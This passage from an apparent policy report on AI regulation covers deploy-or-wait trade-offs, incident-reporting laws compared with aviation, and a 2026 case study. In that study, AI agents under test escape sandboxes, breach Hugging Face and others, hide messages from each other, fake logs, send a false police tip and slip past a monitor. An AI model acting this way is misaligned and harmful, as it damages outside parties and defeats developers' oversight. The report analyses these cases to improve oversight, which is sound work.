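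This comparison favors waiting because it assumes that laboratory tests catch every harmful technology before release. If they catch only half, waiting is worth 6, and deploying first is better once p is above about 14%. In general, waiting is better only if the laboratory's detection rate is more than 36 percentage points higher than the field's. The weaknesses that Bengio and colleagues found in pre-release tests therefore strengthen the case for deploying first, as long as somebody monitors real use.

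Prompt withdrawal matters as much as detection. Suppose the government always detects the harm, but the rest of the response lag takes up half of the second period. If harm and benefit build up evenly, the delay reduces the value of deploying first by 3.5 on average, to 8.5, which is less than the value of waiting. Even with perfect detection, deploying first is better than waiting only if the lag takes up no more than a little over a third of the second period.

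If investment in resilience halves the damage from harm to 75, irreversible deployment is worth 12.5, so it beats waiting even if the government detects nothing. Gans concludes that when adoption is reversible and only use reveals harm, limiting damage makes learning less valuable, because there is less damage for the information to prevent. A government that invests heavily in resilience therefore has less reason to speed up deployment in order to learn, although it also has less to fear from deployment.

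### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is unbounded loss. The power to withdraw a technology protects only the second period. If the cost of harm rises from 150 to 200 per period, deploying first with perfect detection is only as good as waiting and learning without use, and above 200 it is worse. If the first failure could destroy everything, the power to withdraw is useless. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, repeats an older warning that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the right to choose later is credible, the possible loss is limited, and there is a meaningful decision left to make. A deployment that could cause an irreversible catastrophe fails at least the second condition.

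Small trials help when potential losses are very large but proportional to use. If the harm would cause a loss of 1,000 per period, full deployment would lose 30.5 on average, even with perfect detection and withdrawal. A trial at a tenth of the scale would gain 5.5 on average if it did a tenth of the damage and still revealed the harm. But a trial would not limit the loss if a single test of an AI system could cause the whole catastrophe.

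The example also assumes a government that cares only about average outcomes. Deploying first yields 12 on average and waiting yields 9.5, but the worst outcome of deploying first is a loss of 140, while the worst outcome of waiting and learning without use is zero. Many people would give up 2.5 on average to avoid that risk. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume a risk-neutral planner, and acknowledge that the degree of risk aversion has a first-order effect on the answer.

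The example also has no competitors, or even separate firms. A company that would bear only a fifth of the damage values irreversible deployment at 17 and waiting at 9.5, although the same deployment is worth 5 to society. Because firms bear only part of the damage, Acemoglu and Lensman expect them to adopt too quickly without regulation. One of their remedies is a version of the regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors adopt freely and the others wait until a set date.

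Rivals also limit how long a cautious developer or country can wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay progress by no more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. In the paper's scenario, safety research has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57. This takes at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if all computing power is devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the paper assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. In terms of the example, the regulator has to decide whether to wait without knowing whether waiting is worth 9.5 or 2.5.

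Finally, the example assumes that delay does little harm. In it, waiting loses only the first period's benefits, but someone who dies of a disease during that period gets nothing from a cure in the second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stresses this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. His finding assumes a "person-affecting" standpoint, which here means considering the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also counts future generations would give much more weight to a catastrophe that prevented them from existing.

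### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Some learning comes from use and some from the passage of time, so a regulator may not have to choose between the two models. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine them in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting, and it cannot scale back down. The firm also gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from harm. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. This limit caps how far the firm may scale up in each period, and the regulator sets it in light of new information.

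The firm may go slower than the cap without penalty, and the result depends on this freedom. If the firm is keener on the technology than society is, it will hold back only when it has learned something worrying, and society would then want it to hold back too. The regulator does not need to know what the firm has learned. This is a considerable advantage because developers who disagree with regulators have little reason to report their private beliefs truthfully, as *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by the same two economists, argues.

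A speed limit of this kind is both precautionary and adaptive. It differs from the pause that more than 1,000 researchers and executives called for in March 2023, when they asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Acemoglu was among the signatories, according to an article by Gans in Business & Finance. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by the time they wrote, in June 2026, and scaling had taught people a great deal. They do not say where a speed limit should be today, who should set it or how to enforce it. The regulator also has to base the limit on its own information, so it still needs a way to find out what happens when people use the technology.

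## How is an incident report meant to become a rule?

A regulator that wants to learn from how AI is used needs somebody to tell it when things go wrong. In the workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body. Before such a notice can lead to a rule, a law has to define what counts as an incident, what starts the reporting period, how long the developer has to report, who receives the report and what protection the reporter gets. Somebody then has to investigate, compare the report with others and have the power to change the rules. A failure at any of these steps may leave the rules unchanged.

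### The aviation model

Civil aviation probably has the most complete system of this kind. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported the incident to United's internal safety programme, and United warned its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning other airlines. About six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

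The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that pilots and controllers understood clearances differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, then changed the rule. A pilot cleared for an approach must now hold the last assigned altitude until reaching a published part of the route. The FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are getting too close to the ground.

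The FAA could have learned the same lesson from the near miss as from the crash, so in 1975 it set up a channel for reporting near misses. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the agency receiving their reports could also suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since. It removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

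The NTSB investigates accidents, and Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation so that it could criticise the FAA. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules, and nobody may use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. Aviation therefore has separate bodies for collecting people's reports of their own mistakes, investigating crashes and making rules.

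Even this system can be slow to act after investigators have identified a danger. In July 1996, a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing 230 people. Five months later, the NTSB recommended that the FAA reduce flammable vapour in tanks. The FAA first tightened its rules on ignition sources, but it issued the vapour rule only in 2008 and gave airlines until 2017 to finish refitting their aircraft.

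### What the AI laws require

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It recommended that developers be required to report adverse events and that users be able to do so voluntarily. According to Singer and colleagues, it was also the first to outline the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and government checks their claims. New York and Illinois (SB 315) have since adopted similar frameworks.

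New York's definition of a critical safety incident shows how narrow the triggers are. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
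- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

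California uses the same four kinds of incident. The federal government has no equivalent statute, but on 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The main regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Publicity | Penalty |
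|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers; the public may | The same four kinds | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation, for large developers |
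| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | No duty to publish | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
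| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or test AI agents, voluntarily | Control incidents and near misses | None fixed | Public sharing where appropriate | None |

The two state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalty clauses name only large ones. Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

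The federal practices have the broadest definition in one respect, because they cover incidents and near-misses that harm nobody and involve no hacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident" is an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An unauthorised financial transaction would count, and so apparently would Anthropic's 20 visa applications, which would probably not have been reportable in New York.

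But "uninstructed" excludes anything the operator or an attacker told the agent to do. Suppose a user jailbreaks a model and gets expert help with a biological weapon, and the developer discovers this before anyone makes the weapon. The state laws would probably not require a report, because no harm has occurred. The federal practices would not treat it as a control incident, because the model followed the user's instructions. Hoefer notes that the White House's Super Intelligence Force is also looking at jailbreaks, so a federal process may eventually cover such a case.

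### Why most triggers wait for harm

Three of New York's four kinds of incident require actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the Act would not require the developer to report the theft.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found the same pattern in California's law and the EU AI Act. They attribute it to the definitions and data available to legislators. A trigger depends on a definition of the event, and the definition is useful only if somebody holds data showing that the event has happened. When a new danger has not been defined, drafters fall back on harms that the law already recognises, such as death and injury. This also has practical advantages, because a death is relatively easy to establish and a narrow trigger spares a small office from handling large numbers of trivial reports.

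A rule that requires reports only after harm works badly when the developer cannot see whether harm followed. A company may notice that its model has helped somebody with a weapon, but it usually cannot see what that person does next. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule on smallpox, under which a country must report even a single case. They would require an immediate report of help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control.

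They tested their eight criteria on ten incidents, escalating five for international coordination, marking two for an alert and discarding three. One of the discarded three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though they had classed the case as a near miss, so adding pre-harm triggers does not guarantee that the criteria will catch the right cases. The test was also small, and the people who assessed the incidents had designed the criteria.

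Other harms never produce one event large enough to report. Gomez and colleagues cite figures that put the chatbot Grok's peak output at about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might be a moderately serious incident, and only the total looks severe. State law addresses catastrophic harm from a "single incident" and has no provision for adding up related cases, whereas EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

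Some harms have no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule that treated this as an emergency would be in force permanently, yet the problem is too serious to ignore. Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger would be an abnormal change in how often the harm happens, how severe it is or whom it affects.

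### More incidents, or more use?

A trigger based on a change in the incident rate needs a measure of how much people use the system. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year with 1 million deployments, and 60 incidents the next year with 3 million. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 40 per million to 20.

Even the rate can mislead, because it covers only the incidents that somebody reports:

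> reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share reported

If companies reported half of all incidents in the first year and only a quarter in the second, the invented example looks quite different:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1 million | 3 million |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 60 |
| Reported incidents per million | 40 | 20 |
| Share of incidents reported | 50% | 25% |
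| Actual incidents | 80 | 240 |
| Actual incidents per million | 80 | 80 |

Each deployment is then just as dangerous as before, but there are three times as many incidents. A regulator that saw only the reports might conclude that its rules had halved the danger. The total number of incidents also matters in itself, because a system that becomes safer per use can still hurt more people as its use grows.

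*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates harm and use separately. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the trends in use and in harm per use. If both are rising, the problem is "escalating" and calls for an urgent response. If use is rising while harm per use falls, as the reports in the example suggest, the problem is "mitigating", and close monitoring is enough. If fewer people face a higher risk, it is "concentrating", and if neither trend is getting worse, it is "receding".

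Their trial of the method shows how much a count can depend on disclosure. They searched a public database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two cases for 2024. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. At least part of the apparent increase therefore came from a company publishing a number, so the counts don't show that the danger grew 5,000-fold.

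Incident reports under the state laws will not provide most of what this method needs. A report in California or New York must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. It need not include how many people use the model or how often similar events occur. Officials could ask for those figures separately, but without them the legislature will not be able to tell from a yearly summary of incidents whether the models are getting safer.

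### When no reports arrive

A lack of incident reports may mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that somebody noticed and did not report it. Neither state's reporting section requires a developer that reports no incidents to confirm that it looked for them.

Mengesha and colleagues deal with missing data by grading the evidence. Direct measurement from an authoritative source ranks highest, followed by estimates that combine partial sources, and then by expert judgement. If the experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst must call the question "unclassifiable" instead of giving an estimate. This stops a regulator from recording something as safe because data are missing.

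Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow from epidemic surveillance, where officials also have to act on late and incomplete reports. They divide the course of a harm into six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". The first phase means only that evidence is absent, and a government in it should keep looking. Reporting delays alone can produce such gaps. In a press-based record of incidents with automated cars, 57% of months had no incident, and reports appeared on average 170 days after the event. Abraham and colleagues tried to identify the phases by statistics alone and judged the results inadequate. They want expert panels to declare the phase, with the statistics as an aid.

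Both proposals make it harder to mistake a lack of reports for evidence of safety, but neither produces the missing reports. Under an evidence-triggered regime, regulators also need to decide beforehand what they will do while a question remains unclassifiable. If they always do nothing, declining to classify a system has the same effect as finding it safe.

Some reports go missing because the recipient is hard to reach. In May 2026 CISA learned that keys to some of its own cloud accounts were in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the researcher who found them sent nine emails without an answer, and that the warning reached the agency only after he involved a reporter. CISA admitted that its channels "were not well defined". In July it and four allied agencies advised software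 suppliers to keep such reports separate from customer support, acknowledge them within two or three business days, and promise researchers that good-faith work will not breach anti-hacking laws.

Open-weight models create a further gap in reporting, because their developers often cannot see what happens after release. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, suggest extending the duty to report to others in the supply chain, such as companies that build agents on top of a model. They also argue that reports will be unreliable until there are standards for describing and analysing AI incidents.

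### Candour and accountability

A useful incident report explains exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that these details would also be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The National Law Review article, written by a practising lawyer, notes that the federal practices do not mention legal privilege, and suggests that companies run their incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep the available protections. According to the same article, courts and insurers are likely to treat the voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which gives developers a reason to investigate thoroughly even though the legal risk gives them a reason to keep the results private.

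Confidentiality makes it easier to report incidents candidly. California's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) shows that New York does the same. Both states will leave trade secrets and security details out of their yearly summaries. The drawback is that outside researchers cannot check the government's interpretation of an incident, customers cannot compare developers, and people who were harmed may not learn that a report exists.

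Aviation keeps reports of near misses confidential and investigates crashes in public. The state AI laws, by contrast, do not require reports of most near misses, and they keep reports of incidents that may have killed people from the public. The public would probably hear about a disaster with 50 deaths anyway, but it might not learn the cause.

The state laws also give the reporting company less protection than a pilot gets. Neither reporting section stops a regulator from using a report against the company or a court from demanding it as evidence. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and New York's modest fines may do little to offset it. A company that expects a report to cost it far more than $1 million in lawsuits could save money by staying silent if it thinks nobody will find out. California's protections for employees who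 report dangers make silence riskier there.

Giving developers the same immunity as pilots might not solve the problem. A pilot's report can be checked against radar records and accounts from the airline and controllers, whereas an AI developer usually holds nearly all of the evidence. Keeping near misses confidential is therefore easiest to defend if an independent investigator can examine the logs and the findings are published once somebody has been hurt.

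### From report to rule

No AI regime in the table has an equivalent of the NTSB. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public, but the reporting section does not require it to investigate. New York gives the same job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Under the federal practices, companies should preserve logs and model weights, reconstruct what the agent did, and check the key facts with people and models from a different family. The practices also recommend independent auditors, but for now companies largely investigate themselves.

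Comparing reports should reveal patterns that no single company can see. SC Media's *One report, many missions*, an opinion piece on cyberattacks, gives the example of one firm that notices odd logins, another that finds malicious software and a third whose systems stop working. Only an agency that receives all three reports can recognise that the incidents belong to one campaign. AI reports may be harder to combine, because they go to different places. Mengesha and colleagues note that in the EU, reports about high-risk systems are to go to national authorities and reports about the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office, and that nobody has a mandate to consolidate them. Both American states can accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule in place of their own, which would help, but no such rule exists.

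New York has the clearest path from report to rule. Its office can issue regulations, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, and its yearly report must include any changes it recommends to the Act. California's yearly report only has to contain anonymised totals, so legislators would have to draw their own conclusions. Singer and colleagues say that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they treat how the state sorts those reports as one of the choices that will shape the law for years. Some of the people who worked on their report have since moved to organisations with a stake in those choices, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

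The federal government will probably issue more guidance next. NIST plans to revise its main manual on incident response to cover attacks on AI systems, and possibly also harm caused by their malfunction or misuse, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop that informed the plan warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

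The yearly cycle is slow by comparison. If a developer reports an incident to New York in February 2027, the first public summary that has to cover it is due in 2028, and any change to the Act would come later. The office may share the report with other agencies sooner, or use its own power to make rules. Rule-making can also be slow. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, and SC Media describes CISA as still working towards the final rule.

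## What did reporting rules catch when AI agents breached outside systems in 2026?

The first serious test of the new reporting laws came in the summer of 2026, when developers began to disclose that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of them affected an outside party.

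The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a closed test environment. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

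Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it without outside warning. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI discovered its link to the breach almost by accident. On 19 July it began investigating an attack on its own internal systems, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two attacks were the same. It told the public on 21 July.

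### How long each case took

| Case | When it happened | Developer discovered it | Developer told those affected | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 20–21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Services Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | September, 84 days after the breach | By October |
| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |
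| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (it reached two of the three) | 30 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth breach | January | August | By September | September |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

The dates of Anthropic's breaches come from its own posts, and the Philadelphia police confirmed the dates for the false tip. The 84-day figure and the Google dates are less certain because they come from the Mitiga executive's article.

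Detection usually took much longer than notification. In the Philadelphia case, a Claude model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the police a fabricated lead about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the message before any investigator saw it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic took 72 days to discover what had happened and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, and had covered notice to the police, it would have shortened the 81-day delay by about six days.

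Victims can also lose evidence when developers take a long time to notify them. The Mitiga executive says organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Services Australia about a week before logs kept for that long would have been deleted. A victim notified later may have no logs to check the developer's account against.

### Who noticed?

Anthropic found its breaches because of OpenAI's public disclosure. It began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had identified three breaches in a search of 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the internet, although the models had been told they were offline. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the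 breaches. In a letter to the company, Democratic congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them, and complained that it had left most of his questions at least partly unanswered.

Even this search missed a breach from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts it had not scanned, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

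OpenAI had an earlier chance to prevent its breach. According to Casar's summary of the company's technical report, an internal team saw the agents communicating without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but did not escalate the issue. A duty to report near misses might have alerted the government, but it might equally have made no difference, because people who do not think an event is worth raising with their managers are unlikely to report it to a regulator.

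### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require physical or catastrophic harm, which the breach did not cause, so only the fourth, which covers deception, could have applied.

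Under that provision, deceiving the developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the breach might meet any one of these conditions, but that it was far from clear that it met them all.

Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to show. Arnold and Llerena also note that the law exempts only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that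 the exemption covers the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the law's wording.

The condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet. The breach hurt nobody, and breaking into one company's servers is far from causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a developer often cannot know whether a model deceived it, or how much the risk has risen, before an investigation. The law therefore makes the report depend on information that the report is supposed to help produce.

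A mandatory report would not have made this disclosure faster. OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection, while a 15-day deadline starting on 20 July would have run until 4 August. The report would also have been confidential and could have been very short. The gap in the law matters more when a company prefers to say nothing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

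The breach reopened the argument over SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener believes his bill would have covered the breach. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI says the bill's mandatory audits could have helped prevent such incidents. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed so the state could update it. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two Democrats who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna said regulation should come from the federal government. An audit might have caught the warning signs from May, but nobody can show that it would have.

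### What OpenAI told the EU

European officials learned more than California's did. They said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Enforcement of the AI Act was due to begin shortly afterward, so the prospect of a fine may have encouraged the companies to tell the Commission, though they were about to publish anyway.

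OpenAI also filed a formal incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to send one another messages. Reuters had made the case public in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay".

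The EU's broader definition of a serious incident probably gave OpenAI more reason to report there than in California. But GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation afterwards or oblige developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### How independent were the investigations?

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behaviour, and they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. OpenAI limited the period they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says that it began on 26 June. Either way, it excluded the warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure, so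 their analysis explains much more about what the agents did than about why nobody stopped them.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the breaches, and lets employees share confidential information.

Anthropic's conclusions changed as it investigated further. In July it described its breaches as closer to operational failures than to model failures, and said the models appeared to believe they were attacking a simulation. It later said it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed. Its researchers had rerun parts of the worst breach with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model, Mythos 5, mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the breaches partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

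A regulator that had received only the July account might have written a rule that covered only network settings. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require a simple notice first and a full report later when fast reporting would interfere with containing an incident. Anthropic's revision is a good reason to require the full report in every serious case.

### Proposals to close the gaps

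On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Australian one, but not the visa applications or the false police tip, in which no model broke into anything. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*, that the proposal could also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

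In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force demanded disclosure and repair on 9 October. Its demand went further on paper but named no penalties. The task force said late reports would "not be tolerated", according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. A few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process, which Hoefer said in early November the government was still building. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would add incident reporting and independent audits and override some state law, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

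GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September, has the most complete set of proposals. Each of its seven recommendations would apply to something that went wrong in 2026:

| GovAI's recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI staff saw unauthorised communication in May and did not escalate it |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The breaches happened during training or testing |
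| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found the January breach in August because it still had the transcripts |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI's disclosure |
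| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Anthropic looked for breaches only after OpenAI had announced one |

Most of these recommendations take effect after someone notices a problem, but the longest delays in 2026 came before that. OpenAI's proposal is narrower but addresses detection more directly, because it would require developers to look for problems. Monitoring can still fail, however. When Anthropic tried one of its new monitoring tools on the Mythos 5 case, the tool missed the breach because the model's stated reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation.

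### Learning or luck?

Supporters of evidence-triggered regulation can reasonably count 2026 as a success. The known breaches did limited damage. Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, which led to an outside investigation and better monitoring. Within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, three federal agencies had published practices for handling such incidents. A licence required only at release would not have prevented the breaches, because they happened while developers were testing their models. Stricter testing requirements could have caused more breaches unless the rules also covered the security of the tests.

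A less flattering reading is that nearly all of this learning depended on voluntary disclosure and luck. OpenAI would probably have traced the Hugging Face breach without the public notice, since its investigation had already found the stolen credentials. But Anthropic might never have searched its records if OpenAI had not disclosed its breach, and California's reporting rules did not require Anthropic to report the three breaches it found. Nobody knows how many developers have not searched their records, or have searched them and not disclosed the results.

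The second reading fits the evidence on detection better. The damage stayed small largely because the agents were pursuing narrow goals, such as passing a test, and reporting rules played no part in that. In several of these cases, an agent with a more harmful aim could have used the same access for months. The incidents did lead to learning afterwards, but it began with companies that chose to publish.

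The legislators who wrote the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. In early September they asked the leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They still wanted government action but expected AI to advance faster than "the current speed of government action", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

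## Can liability after harm make developers careful beforehand?

A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to look for failures before any harm occurs, even if it lacks goodwill and no regulator tells it to. Tort law, which decides when a victim can recover a loss from whoever caused it, already applies to AI developers, and opponents of precaution such as Thierer often name it as their preferred alternative.

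### How expected damages work

The standard model, which Shavell (2005) surveys in *Liability for Accidents*, treats safety as a cost to weigh against expected harm. If x is what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care and h the harm, society does best when the firm minimises

> x + p(x) × h

In an invented example, a chatbot failure would do $10 million of harm, and the developer has three options:

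| Spending on care | Chance of failure | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
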